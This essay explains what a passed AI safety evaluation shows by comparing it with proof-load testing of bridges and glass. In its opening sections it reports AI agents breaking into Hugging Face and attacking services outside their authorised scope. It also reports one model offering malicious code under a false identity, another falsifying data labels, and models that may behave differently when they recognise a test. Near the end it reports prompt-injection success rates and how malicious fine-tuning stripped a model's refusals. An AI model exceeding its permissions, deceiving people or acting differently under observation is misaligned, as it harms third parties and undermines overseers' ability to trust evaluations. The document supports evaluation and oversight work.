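# What passing a safety evaluation tells us about future AI behaviour

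## What is a safety evaluation, and what does a pass claim?

A safety evaluation is a test meant to help people judge the harm an AI system could cause. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run more. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the release. Some evaluations consist of exam questions on virology. In others, the model works in a simulated office and testers count how often it does something nobody authorised, while in others, attackers try to break the model's protections. A pass is a result on the acceptable side of a threshold set for the evaluation, often zero observed failures.

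These results inform the decision to release a model, which rests on the inference that a model that passed a finite set of tests will be acceptably safe in future use. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this reasoning for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators list the ways a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and hold the model back if it succeeds. If it fails, they take it to be unlikely to have the dangerous capability and therefore safe to deploy. This last step is usually implicit, and it holds only if the evaluators thought of every relevant threat, if failure at the proxy task rules out success at the harmful one, and if the evaluators elicited everything the model can do.

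The phrase "acceptably safe" comes from older branches of engineering, where the builder of an aircraft or a reactor writes a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. This definition allows some risk to remain and limits the claim to one context. A passed evaluation is a piece of evidence for such an argument, which someone still has to make.

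### Cannot, does not, cannot be made to

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts evaluations by whether they examine a model's outputs or the effect of those outputs on people and other systems. It warns that both kinds measure proxies. For example, evaluators don't carry out a real biological attack to see whether a model helps. Sorting evaluations by the claim a pass supports is more useful for interpreting the pass.

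A capability evaluation supports the claim that a model *cannot* do something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four evaluations for the company's "Critical" level of biological capability, roughly the point at which a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. One asks the model to predict which mutations will arise as a virus of bacteria and a ring of bacterial DNA evolve together. Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. OpenAI also describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might draw out more. The pass therefore means that these testers did not get the model to reach the threshold with these methods, which is a weaker claim than saying the model cannot reach it.

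Whether a model passes can depend on how the evaluator scores refusals. On a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, used for a lower threshold, Astra scored 63.33%, well under the expert baseline of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted each refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, which turned a pass into a fail. OpenAI rightly took this more cautious reading, because a refusal is evidence about what the model is willing to do, but very little evidence about what it knows.

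A pass also requires a threshold to compare the result with. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed an Anthropic system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed that the company's newest model had not reached its second biology threshold, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. Without an answer, an outsider cannot work out how likely a dangerous model would have been to get the same verdict.

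Behaviour evaluations support a different claim, that the model *does not* do something, whether or not it could. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents, stuck on hard hacking problems in a test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation around the same kind of problem. It took the hardest tasks from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and planted a second, easier target in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, although it was able to. When OpenAI instructed it to attack the same services in a separate experiment, some of the attacks succeeded.

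OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts that zero beside the statement that customers can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". This markets the model by inferring its future behaviour from a test result. OpenAI is more careful in the system card, where it notes that the evaluation covers two planted services during unusually difficult challenges and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

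Safeguard evaluations test whether people *can make* the model do harm. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected indirect prompt injection attacks on Astra. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else. The estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement and names no passing mark. Any claim based on this result has to state how many attempts the attacker gets, because allowing 500 attempts is a different test from allowing 15.

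A claim that a model passed also has to specify which safeguards were switched on. SecureBio (2026), in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, describes tests of several versions of Astra's successor, which had the same underlying model but different safeguards. One benchmark consists of requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past commercial suppliers' screening. An early version, with the separate biology filters off, refused 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them even without the filters. Every version with full production safeguards also refused all of them. A version stripped of biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the task. The capability was therefore present throughout, and the refusals measured the safeguards around it.

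This matters when a company sells one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A finding about what the model can do applies to both products, but a finding that attackers failed to get past Fable's safeguards applies only to Fable.

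### Three gaps between the test and later use

A released model handles far more tasks than any test contains. To estimate how Astra would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff and had a monitor label the results. The monitor flagged 34 cases, or 0.063%, as serious misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The rate per task is very low, as OpenAI says, but a million similar tasks at that rate would produce about 630 flags. Such a test can also miss rarer failures entirely. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would have a 58% chance of not appearing in a replay of this size.

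Test inputs differ from those in deployment because evaluators choose the test situations, while the deployment distribution (the mix of inputs and situations a system meets in actual use) depends on users, attackers and accident. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra targeted open-source projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by offering them malicious code under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI had planted services to catch a similar fault, in which a model leaves its authorised scope while stuck on a hard problem, and counted no cases. UK AISI cautions that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and that it is unclear how far this influenced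 its actions.

*A changed system or world.* Lee and colleagues write that in classical engineering, the safety argument is largely settled once the builder has validated a fixed design. AI systems can keep changing after validation. Owners fine-tune them (train them further on new material) or change the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, and a supplier may update the underlying model outside the owner's control. Results can also differ between versions. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra fell short of its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the next version, launched on 17 November, had reached that threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly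 with scale. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if attackers learn new techniques or someone connects it to a bank account.

Extra work on one gap does little to close the others. Running the planted-services test a hundred times as often would give a much more precise estimate of how Astra behaves around planted services, but almost no information about how it behaves around open-source projects or how the version OpenAI ships in the spring will behave.

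### Load, resistance, failure probability and hazard rate

Structural engineers have long had to judge future safety from finite tests, and they have words for the parts of the problem. The *load* is what service demands of a structure: the weight of a crowd, the force of the wind. The *resistance* is the largest load that the structure can bear. Engineers seldom know it exactly, so they describe it with a probability distribution. The structure fails when the load exceeds the resistance, and the *failure probability* is the chance of that happening over a stated period:

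P(failure) = P(load > resistance)

Suppose the heaviest crowd on a footbridge in a year weighs 40 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and an engineer estimates that the bridge can hold 70 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 8. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, the bridge's capacity minus the crowd's weight averages 30 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 10 (the square root of 6² + 8²). The bridge fails if this margin falls below zero. That is three standard deviations below the average, so the probability of failure is about 0.13%, or one in 740. If the bridge held a 60-tonne test load, the engineer could rule out capacities below 60 tonnes but would learn nothing about how large next year's crowd will be.

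The *hazard rate* brings in time. It is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given survival so far. If T is the moment of failure, the hazard rate at time t is

h(t) = P(t < T ≤ t + Δt, given T > t) / Δt, for a very small Δt.

A constant hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a failure probability of about 4.9% over fifty years. Hazard rates can also change over time. They fall when the weak items in a batch break early and leave the strong ones, and they rise with fatigue and corrosion. A long record of survival can therefore be reassuring when the hazard is falling, but a reason for inspection when it is rising.

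For AI systems, it often makes more sense to count uses than years. Safeguard tests fit the vocabulary fairly well, with the attacker's effort as the load. Gray Swan's 8.5% is then the probability of failure at a load of 15 attempts. It is much less clear what the load would be in a behaviour evaluation, or whether anyone could say which of two office tasks is the heavier load.

### How far a pass should move an opinion

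Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. It is simplest in odds. A 20% chance that a model is dangerous means one chance of danger for every four of acceptability, so the odds on danger are 1 to 4. The *prior* odds are those before seeing the result and the *posterior* odds those after it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The chance that a system is dangerous and passes is P(dangerous) × P(pass, given dangerous), and the chance that it is acceptable and passes is P(acceptable) × P(pass, given acceptable). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of danger among systems that pass.

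If an acceptable model is four times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by a likelihood ratio of 1/4. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 16, which is a probability of 1 in 17, or about 6%. For example, if 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 96% of acceptable models and 24% of dangerous ones pass the test, then 768 acceptable models and 48 dangerous ones pass. The dangerous models are 48 of the 816 that pass, or about 6%.

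To interpret a pass, we need to know how often dangerous models pass as well as how often acceptable ones do. If the two rates are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass should not change anyone's opinion. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, came close to this conclusion about some of its results for Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in up to half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo had only three days. OpenAI reports that Apollo concluded the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Estimating the likelihood ratio requires experiments with models known to be dangerous.

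Even people who agree on the ratio can end up far apart. Here is the same pass, with its ratio of 1/4, in the hands of three assessors:

| Assessor | Probability of danger before | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of danger after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| In between | 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 16 | about 6% |
| Confident | 2% | 1 to 49 | 1 to 196 | about 0.5% |

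All three have learned the same amount, since each has cut the odds of danger to a quarter of what they were. But if release requires a probability of danger under 1%, only the confident assessor would approve it. The assessor in between would need three such passes and the worried one four, assuming each pass is fresh evidence. A dangerous model that passed the first test because it recognised that it was being tested will probably pass the next three in the same way.

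## How does surviving a proof load make a bridge more trustworthy?

A bridge that cannot hold 60 tonnes has no chance of passing a 60-tonne load test. In Bayes' rule, a pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of zero for the hypothesis that the bridge is too weak to hold that load, so a single pass rules out that hypothesis, however worried the assessor was beforehand. Few AI evaluations can rule out a flaw with a single pass.

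Engineers apply a *proof load*, a load at or above what they expect in service, to show that a structure can bear it. Before countries had calibrated safety factors, builders loaded new bridges to reassure the public, using weights with no statistical basis. Today old bridges are the main concern. De Vries (2026) reports in *Structural reliability updating through proof load testing*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft University of Technology, that about 60% of bridges and viaducts in the Netherlands date from before 1975. Older bridges often lack drawings, traffic has grown heavier, and the materials may have decayed, but a load test examines the bridge in its current condition.

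### Truncation

Suppose that before the test an engineer describes the resistance R with a density f(r) and a distribution F(r), which is the probability that R is no more than r. The bridge then holds a test load q. Every value of R up to q has become impossible, so the density there drops to zero. Values above q keep their proportions to one another, because a bridge that can hold 80 tonnes and one that can hold 90 were both certain to pass. The density that remains adds up to 1 − F(q), and dividing by that number brings the total back to 1:

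density of R after the test = f(r) / (1 − F(q)) for r above q, and 0 otherwise

This is *truncation*: removing the part of a distribution that an observation has ruled out, then rescaling the rest. The chance that a later load l breaks the bridge follows directly:

P(failure under l, given survival of q) = (F(l) − F(q)) / (1 − F(q)) for l above q, and 0 otherwise

Nobody knows next year's largest load, so the engineer works out this probability for each possible load and averages the results, weighting each by how likely the load is.

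In this example, a bridge's resistance in tonnes has the distribution F(r) = 1 − exp(−(r/100)^10). Half of such bridges can hold more than 96 tonnes, and about one in a hundred cannot hold 63. The year's largest load is 50 tonnes with probability 0.90, 60 with probability 0.09 and 70 with probability 0.01.

| Largest load of the year | Probability of that load | Chance of failure under it, no test | After surviving 45 tonnes | After surviving 60 tonnes |
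|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes | 0.90 | 0.00098 | 0.00064 | 0 |
| 60 tonnes | 0.09 | 0.00603 | 0.00569 | 0 |
| 70 tonnes | 0.01 | 0.02785 | 0.02752 | 0.02196 |
| Whole year | | 0.00170 | 0.00136 | 0.00022 |

Without a test, the bridge has a 0.17% chance of failing within the year. Surviving 60 tonnes cuts this to about 0.022%, nearly eight times lower. Surviving 45 tonnes cuts it by only a fifth, because that test screens out just the weakest 0.034% of bridges of this kind and leaves nearly all of those that could fail under 50 or 60 tonnes.

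After the 60-tonne test, the bridge can fail only if its capacity is between 60 and 70 tonnes and a 70-tonne load occurs that year. Passing a 70-tonne test would therefore reduce the calculated risk to exactly zero, but nobody should believe that figure, because it depends on the example's assumption that no load exceeds 70 tonnes. If there were also one chance in a thousand of an 80-tonne load in a given year, a bridge that had survived 70 tonnes would still have about one chance in 13,000 of failing that year.

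The test also carries a 0.6% chance that the bridge fails under the 60 tonnes, about three and a half times the risk of a year in service. Over ten years (if strength stays constant and each year's load is independent of the last), an untested bridge has a 0.64% chance of failing under traffic. With the test, that chance falls to 0.21%, but the total, including collapse during the test, rises to 0.81%, because the test adds a heavy load without making the bridge stronger. People are still safer, because most of the weak bridges now fail during the test, when the road is closed and nobody is underneath.

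### Proof load factors

In the United States, engineers set the weight of the test by multiplying the standard traffic load by a *proof load factor*. The *Manual for Bridge Evaluation* puts this factor at 1.4 unless the particular bridge requires an adjustment. De Vries traces this default to a basic probabilistic analysis from 1993. For other trades, the engineering text *Overload Proof Test* describes overloads of 1.25 to 1.5 as common and gives 2.0 for lifting equipment.

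The argument behind the American factor requires no assumption about the bridge's strength. If the bridge held its own weight plus the test load, its strength is at least that total. It can fail later only if its own weight plus the traffic exceeds its strength, which requires traffic heavier than the test load. The chance of failure is therefore at most the chance of such traffic, whatever the bridge's weight and strength. De Vries calls this the lower-bound approach because it gives the least reliability that a pass can establish. It is very cautious. In the example above, it would put the annual risk after a 60-tonne test at 1%, the probability of a 70-tonne year, instead of 0.022%.

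De Vries recalculated the factors with data from sensors that weigh passing trucks on four Dutch motorways. The American load models have axles of 145 kilonewtons and the European one has axles of 300, so the American models needed much larger factors to reach the same level of safety. We therefore can't judge how safe a factor of 1.4 is without knowing the standard load it multiplies. Spans of around 30 metres needed a higher factor than most, which de Vries attributes to long, heavy vehicles that usually need a special permit and that the load models represent poorly. The data contained no vehicles moving slower than 40 km/h, so they missed traffic jams, which he expects would raise the factors for long bridges.

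Engineers usually state the target as a *reliability index*, written β, which expresses the failure probability on another scale. The footbridge whose margin lay three standard deviations above zero had an index of 3 and a failure probability of 0.13%. For existing Dutch motorway bridges, de Vries requires an index of at least 4 in every year, which is a failure probability of about 1 in 32,000. Even after surviving its 60-tonne load, the bridge in the worked example would have an index of about 3.5, which is below that requirement.

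### Uncertain loads and lucky passes

The formula for truncation applies only if the engineer knows exactly what load the bridge withstood. The test trucks are easy to weigh, but the engineer must calculate how much force they produce at the weakest point of the deck, and that calculation may be wrong. De Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2024), in *Structural reliability updating using monitoring data from in-situ load testing*, explain that this uncertainty makes the cut-off gradual, leaving some probability that the bridge's strength is below the intended load. If the test load is a random quantity Q, the engineer multiplies the density f(r) by the probability that Q was no greater than r, and then rescales the result.

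If the 60-tonne test was really equivalent to either 55 or 65 tonnes, with equal probability, the annual failure probability after a pass would be 0.036% instead of 0.022%. The two possible errors don't cancel, because the extra bridges that a 55-tonne test would let through are the weakest of those in doubt and so the most likely to fail later.

Part of this problem disappears when the test resembles normal use. If engineers load the bridge with heavy vehicles and use the same calculation for the test and for later traffic, an error in that calculation affects both. De Vries and colleagues therefore simplify their model by assuming that the error is the same in both.

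A bridge may also pass partly by luck. *Reliability of Structures that Pass Imperfect Proof Load Tests* (2019), a conference paper from Western University in Canada, reports a feeling among practitioners that "you can always pass a proof load test". It proposes that engineers estimate the probability α that the bridge would fail the same test if repeated. They then shrink the lower tail of the resistance distribution until the probability of a resistance below the test load equals α, instead of cutting the tail off.

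The effect can be large. If α is 0.1% for the 60-tonne test, and the engineer shrinks the tail evenly, the annual failure probability after a pass is about 0.047%, more than double the figure for a clean cut. If α is 0.6%, the pass doesn't lower the failure probability, because 0.6% was already the chance of failing before anyone ran the test. For such a sturdy kind of bridge, a pass is therefore evidence of safety only if the engineer is more than 99.4% sure that the result would repeat.

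### The prior, and de Vries's Bayesian method

For a real bridge, the distribution F is the engineer's prior, based on drawings, old design standards, material samples or very little. Two engineers may disagree about F, but a pass brings their risk estimates closer together. Suppose a second engineer is less sure of the bridge's strength in the worked example and replaces the exponent 10 with 5, which spreads the distribution out. Before the test, this engineer puts the annual risk at 3.6%, 21 times the first engineer's figure. After the bridge survives 60 tonnes, the second engineer's figure is 0.086%, about four times the first's. The estimates move closer because truncation removes the low strengths, which the engineers disagreed about most.

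They still disagree by a factor of four, though, and de Vries's results show that this can decide whether a bridge meets the standard. His example is a 10-metre concrete slab bridge, typical of many in the Netherlands. The heaviest traffic of an average year applies a bending moment of 1,150 kilonewton-metres, and the test applies 1,800. He tried four deliberately vague priors for the strength left over after the bridge has carried its own weight. After a pass, they gave annual reliability indices from 3.95 to 4.29, which de Vries finds largely consistent. These correspond to annual failure probabilities from about one in 26,000 to one in 112,000. The required index is 4, so the same bridge with the same test result would fall short under one prior and meet the standard under the other three. The lower-bound approach gave 3.43.

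A vague prior also makes the test look dangerous. When de Vries included decay and growing traffic in the calculation, the first test load had to rise to 2,000 kilonewton-metres to reach the required reliability. The calculated chance of the bridge failing during that test was about 38%. That figure is high mostly because the engineer knew so little about the bridge, and de Vries takes it as a reason to gather more information before loading the bridge.

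The engineer is unsure about more than the bridge's strength. De Vries's model also includes uncertainty about the weight of the deck, errors in the formula for strength, and errors in calculating the effect of loads. All of these help determine whether the bridge survives, so survival is evidence about each of them, and some of the confidence gained from a pass is confidence in the calculations. Suppose an engineer thinks a nominal 60-tonne test is equally likely to strain the bridge as much as 54 tonnes should or as much as 66 tonnes should. Survival makes the lower figure more likely, since more bridges survive 54 tonnes. Its probability rises only from 50% to 50.3%, because the bridge was very likely to pass either way. The increase would be much larger if failure had been a real possibility.

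With this many unknowns, nobody can write down the new distribution by hand. De Vries has a computer do the following:

1. Draw a large number of imaginary bridges from the prior, each with its own strength, weight and calculation errors.
2. Apply the past traffic and the test load to each, and discard those that fail.
3. Apply a random year of future traffic to the ones that remain.
4. Count the failures.

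For the bridge in the worked example, if we start with a million imaginary bridges and ignore past traffic, the 60-tonne test would eliminate about 6,000. Of the 994,000 left, about 220 would fail in the following year, which is the 0.022% from before. The procedure works with any prior. It treats a proof load as a very heavy vehicle crossing the bridge, so it can also use ordinary traffic as evidence, because each truck that crosses safely is a small test.

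### Measuring the bridge while loading it

Truncation uses only the fact that the bridge held, though the test may take days to prepare. Engineers apply the load in steps, with sensors all over the structure, and its response gives some indication of how much strength is left. Traditionally they use the readings only to decide when to stop, for example when the steel stretches past a fixed limit. De Vries uses them to estimate the bridge's resistance.

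Researchers first load similar concrete beams in a laboratory until they break, and at each step they record the width of the cracks and the ratio of the final breaking load to the current load. Engineers then load the bridge in steps and measure its cracks in the same way. Narrow cracks suggest a high ratio and therefore a large reserve. After each step, the engineers multiply the estimated ratio by the current load to get a distribution of possible resistances, and remove the values below the load the bridge has just survived. They use this updated distribution to calculate the risk in future service, and stop loading when that risk is low enough or the next step looks too dangerous.

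De Vries tried this on two cases. The first was an imaginary slab bridge, with crack data from five laboratory beams. The bridge reached the required index of 4 at a test load of 1.26 times the characteristic traffic load (a high value that traffic rarely exceeds). The lower-bound approach needed 1.59 times, so the test load could be about 20% lower. The second case was De Beek, a viaduct from 1963 that engineers had already load-tested. Here de Vries used the strain in the reinforcing steel as the indicator, and a computer model in place of the laboratory beams. The required load fell from 1.55 to 1.12 times the characteristic load, which de Vries gives as a reduction of about 25%.

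Both savings are relative to a method that ignores everything known about the bridge's strength, so they would probably be smaller against a baseline that used a decent structural model. They also depend on how closely the laboratory beams resemble the real deck. Cracks narrower than 0.08 millimetres gave erratic readings, and at moderate loads most cracks are that narrow. In their earlier version of the first case, de Vries and colleagues found that the index would drop by 0.5 to 1 if the cracks were ten times as wide as they had assumed. That is a serious loss when the target is 4, although the result still stayed above the lower bound. In *Structural reliability updating on the basis of proof load testing*, the journal article on the two cases, de Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues expect monitoring to reduce test loads in most cases.

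The measurements also help with the danger of the test. The calculated chance that the imaginary slab would fail during loading was about 4%.

### Proof sampling

A road authority with forty bridges of the same design would like to test two and trust the rest. Engineers call this *proof sampling*. *Probabilistic Models for Proof Load Testing* (Grigoriu and Hall, 1984) gives the standard result for the strength of the untested members of a lot after the tested ones have passed. Testing a sample is virtually as good as testing every member if strengths within the lot are highly correlated, but pointless if they are uncorrelated. In an example with factory-made roof trusses, whose strengths had a moderately high correlation, testing two trusses in place was enough to avoid more expensive alternatives.

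*Probabilistic Models for Prototype Testing* (Grigoriu and Lind, 1982) mentions several ordinary causes of the correlation, including shared workmanship, steel from the same melt, and timber of similar species from the same region. A pass is evidence about the workmanship or material that the tested and untested members share, so the engineer also learns something about the untested members.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a batch of trusses contains bad steel. Half the trusses in a bad batch would fail the test, compared with 1% in a good one. Before any test, a given truss has a 5.9% chance of being too weak to pass. If two trusses from the batch pass, the chance that the steel is bad drops from 10% to 2.8%, and the chance that an untested truss is too weak drops to 2.4%. If instead each truss had an independent 5.9% chance of being too weak, two or even twenty passes would leave the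 chance for every untested truss at 5.9%.

Engineers can make up for untested parts by loading the tested ones more heavily. De Vries calculated the necessary increases, called *transfer factors*, for bridges made of separate slabs. If a bridge has ten parts that could fail by bending and engineers test only one, the test load has to be 1.25 times as high as it would be for that part alone. If they test five, the factor falls to 1.07. For failure in shear, where the concrete near a support cracks diagonally, strength varies more from place to place, and the factors are 1.76 and 1.25. De Vries adds that when the parts differ too much, no increase in load is enough. The engineer then has to sort them into more uniform groups and test each group separately.

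The same reasoning applies within a single bridge, which fails if any critical part fails. For a two-span slab, de Vries found that after tests at three positions, each of the 19 critical points he checked had a reliability index of at least 4. The index for the whole bridge was 3.6, which corresponds to about five times the failure probability that an index of 4 allows.

### When the test weakens the survivors

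Truncation assumes that the bridge is as strong after the test as before. But the load may damage the bridge. One that could hold 61 tonnes may pass a test at 60 and afterwards hold only 55, so passing would not show that it can still hold 60. This is one reason engineers load bridges in small steps and look for new cracks.

The clearest evidence that a proof test can backfire comes from glass. In *Proof Testing of Ceramics* (1979), Ritter, Oates and colleagues scratched over 2,000 microscope slides, each with the same blast of grit. They first measured the strength of 79 slides by bending them to breaking point in liquid nitrogen, where cracks hardly grow before the final break. They then stressed groups of 50 slides enough to break about 40% of each group, varying the surroundings and how fast they removed the load, and measured the strength of the survivors.

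In theory, truncation leaves survivors that are stronger as a group than the original slides, because the weak ones are gone. This happened in five of the 13 combinations of conditions. In six others, the survivors were no stronger than the untested slides, although the test had destroyed a large share of each group. In the remaining two, both in ordinary air with slow unloading, the survivors were weaker. When the researchers unloaded the slides quickly in the same air, the strengths improved roughly as theory predicted. They could not explain one result, from slides tested in water, that did not fit the pattern.

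A companion theory paper by Fuller, Wiederhorn and colleagues (1979), also titled *Proof Testing of Ceramics*, explains why the unloading matters so much. Water helps cracks grow in stressed glass, and a longer crack makes a piece weaker. While the load is rising, a piece that has become too weak breaks. While the load is falling, a piece can keep weakening without breaking, as long as the stress on it falls faster than its strength. It can then pass the test with very little strength left.

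In their simplest model, a survivor's lowest possible strength depends on the material, the surroundings and the speed of unloading, but not on the size of the proof load. For glass in moist air, tested at a proof stress of 65% of the typical strength, survivors were guaranteed only 3.5% of the typical strength after slow unloading at 1 megapascal per second, and 35% after unloading a thousand times faster. A higher proof load would have broken more pieces without raising either guarantee. *Minimum Strength of Ceramics After Proof Testing* (Ichikawa, 1988) refined the equations for the different stages of crack growth and also started from a minimum strength below the proof stress.

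Assuming more realistic crack growth, Fuller and colleagues found that at intermediate unloading speeds, some pieces that would otherwise have broken survive with greatly reduced strength. This leaves a few very weak pieces among many strong ones, a mix they call potentially dangerous for structural materials. A sample of 30 survivors, the number Ritter and colleagues had for each condition, could easily contain none of the very weak pieces. Ritter and colleagues estimated that they would have needed about 10,000 survivors to show conclusively that the proof test had removed every piece weaker than the proof load.

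They also warned against concluding that an imperfect proof test is useless. Their slides all had the same kind of fine scratches, but in a real production run a few pieces may have gross flaws from a manufacturing mistake, and even a slow test in damp air would almost certainly break those pieces.

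## Can an AI evaluation work as a proof load?

An engineer who has seen a bridge hold 60 tonnes can conclude that it will hold 50 next week. The conclusion rests on four conditions, which bridges meet so often that engineers rarely need to state them:

- Loads can be ordered, so a bridge that holds a heavy load would also have held a lighter one in the same place.
- The test load is at least as heavy as the loads in service.
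- The bridge that holds the test trucks is the one that will carry the traffic.
- The bridge is as strong after the test as it was during it.

Some AI capability evaluations come fairly close to meeting all four conditions. Behaviour evaluations fall much further short, mainly because nobody knows how to rank their loads.

### Elicitation as the load

The best candidate for a load is *elicitation*, the effort put into drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. The resistance is then the least effort that would make the model dangerously capable. If a well-equipped team tries hard to make a model dangerous and fails, users with less skill and money should fail too.

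Suppose an assessor estimates a 10% chance that making a model dangerous would take $1 million of effort or less, and a 5% chance that it would take between $1 million and $10 million. A team spends $1 million and fails. Truncation removes the 10% and rescales the 5% to 5/90, or about 5.6%. The estimated chance that an attacker could succeed falls from 10% to zero with $1 million, and from 15% to about 5.6% with $10 million.

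This assumes that the team spent its money as effectively as an attacker would. If a cleverer attacker could have achieved the same for $300,000, and half of the original 10% chance came from attacks costing more than that, an attacker with $1 million would still have about a 5.3% chance of success.

Computing time gives the clearest ordering. A model works through a task by producing tokens (short pieces of text), so a run of 10 million tokens contains a run of one million. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI gave models much larger token budgets than benchmarks usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. They counted a task as solved once a model submitted a correct answer, so a larger budget could never lower the score. This scoring rule suits a capability evaluation, because an attacker may need only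 one success. It is less suitable for judging reliability, because a model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which happened most on a medical benchmark.

The extra budget helped a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. A model that fails one of these challenges at the cap might solve it for an attacker who can pay for more tokens, so the test load is not clearly above the loads in service.

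Evaluators also put more effort into testing some models than others. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI systems can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolding for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. METR treats its results as lower bounds for this reason. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how testers elicited them is a claim about a testing configuration. A load test certificate would have the same problem if it omitted the weight of the trucks.

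The ordering also fails when attackers can choose between methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risks of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and alter. Safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another. Researchers measure the attacker's effort in tokens, training steps or computing power, and even the choice of training examples makes a large difference. So the fact that a safeguard survived a long attack of one kind doesn't imply that it would survive a short attack of another.

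Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, since earthquakes and floods can't be measured on one scale. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their experience with safety-critical systems to describe the usual solution. Engineers identify the worst credible event of each kind, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them all. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be hard to list enough kinds of event for AI.

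### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly tested how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although an attacker could retrain it to stop refusing. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and then measured how dangerous it was (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They call this *malicious fine-tuning*.

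The researchers trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from several expert datasets. Another OpenAI model, o3, also inserted errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a system to find hidden text, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

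OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if the model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company had already judged o3 to be below High, so the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology questions as their main comparison. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

Removing the refusals greatly changed some results. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It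 still did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though it had been trained for that task.

The training made little difference in hacking. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team also tried other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

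OpenAI's test is a good approximation of a proof load. The company altered the model using its best training methods, which few attackers could match at the time, and then tested the altered version, which is what an attacker would use. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

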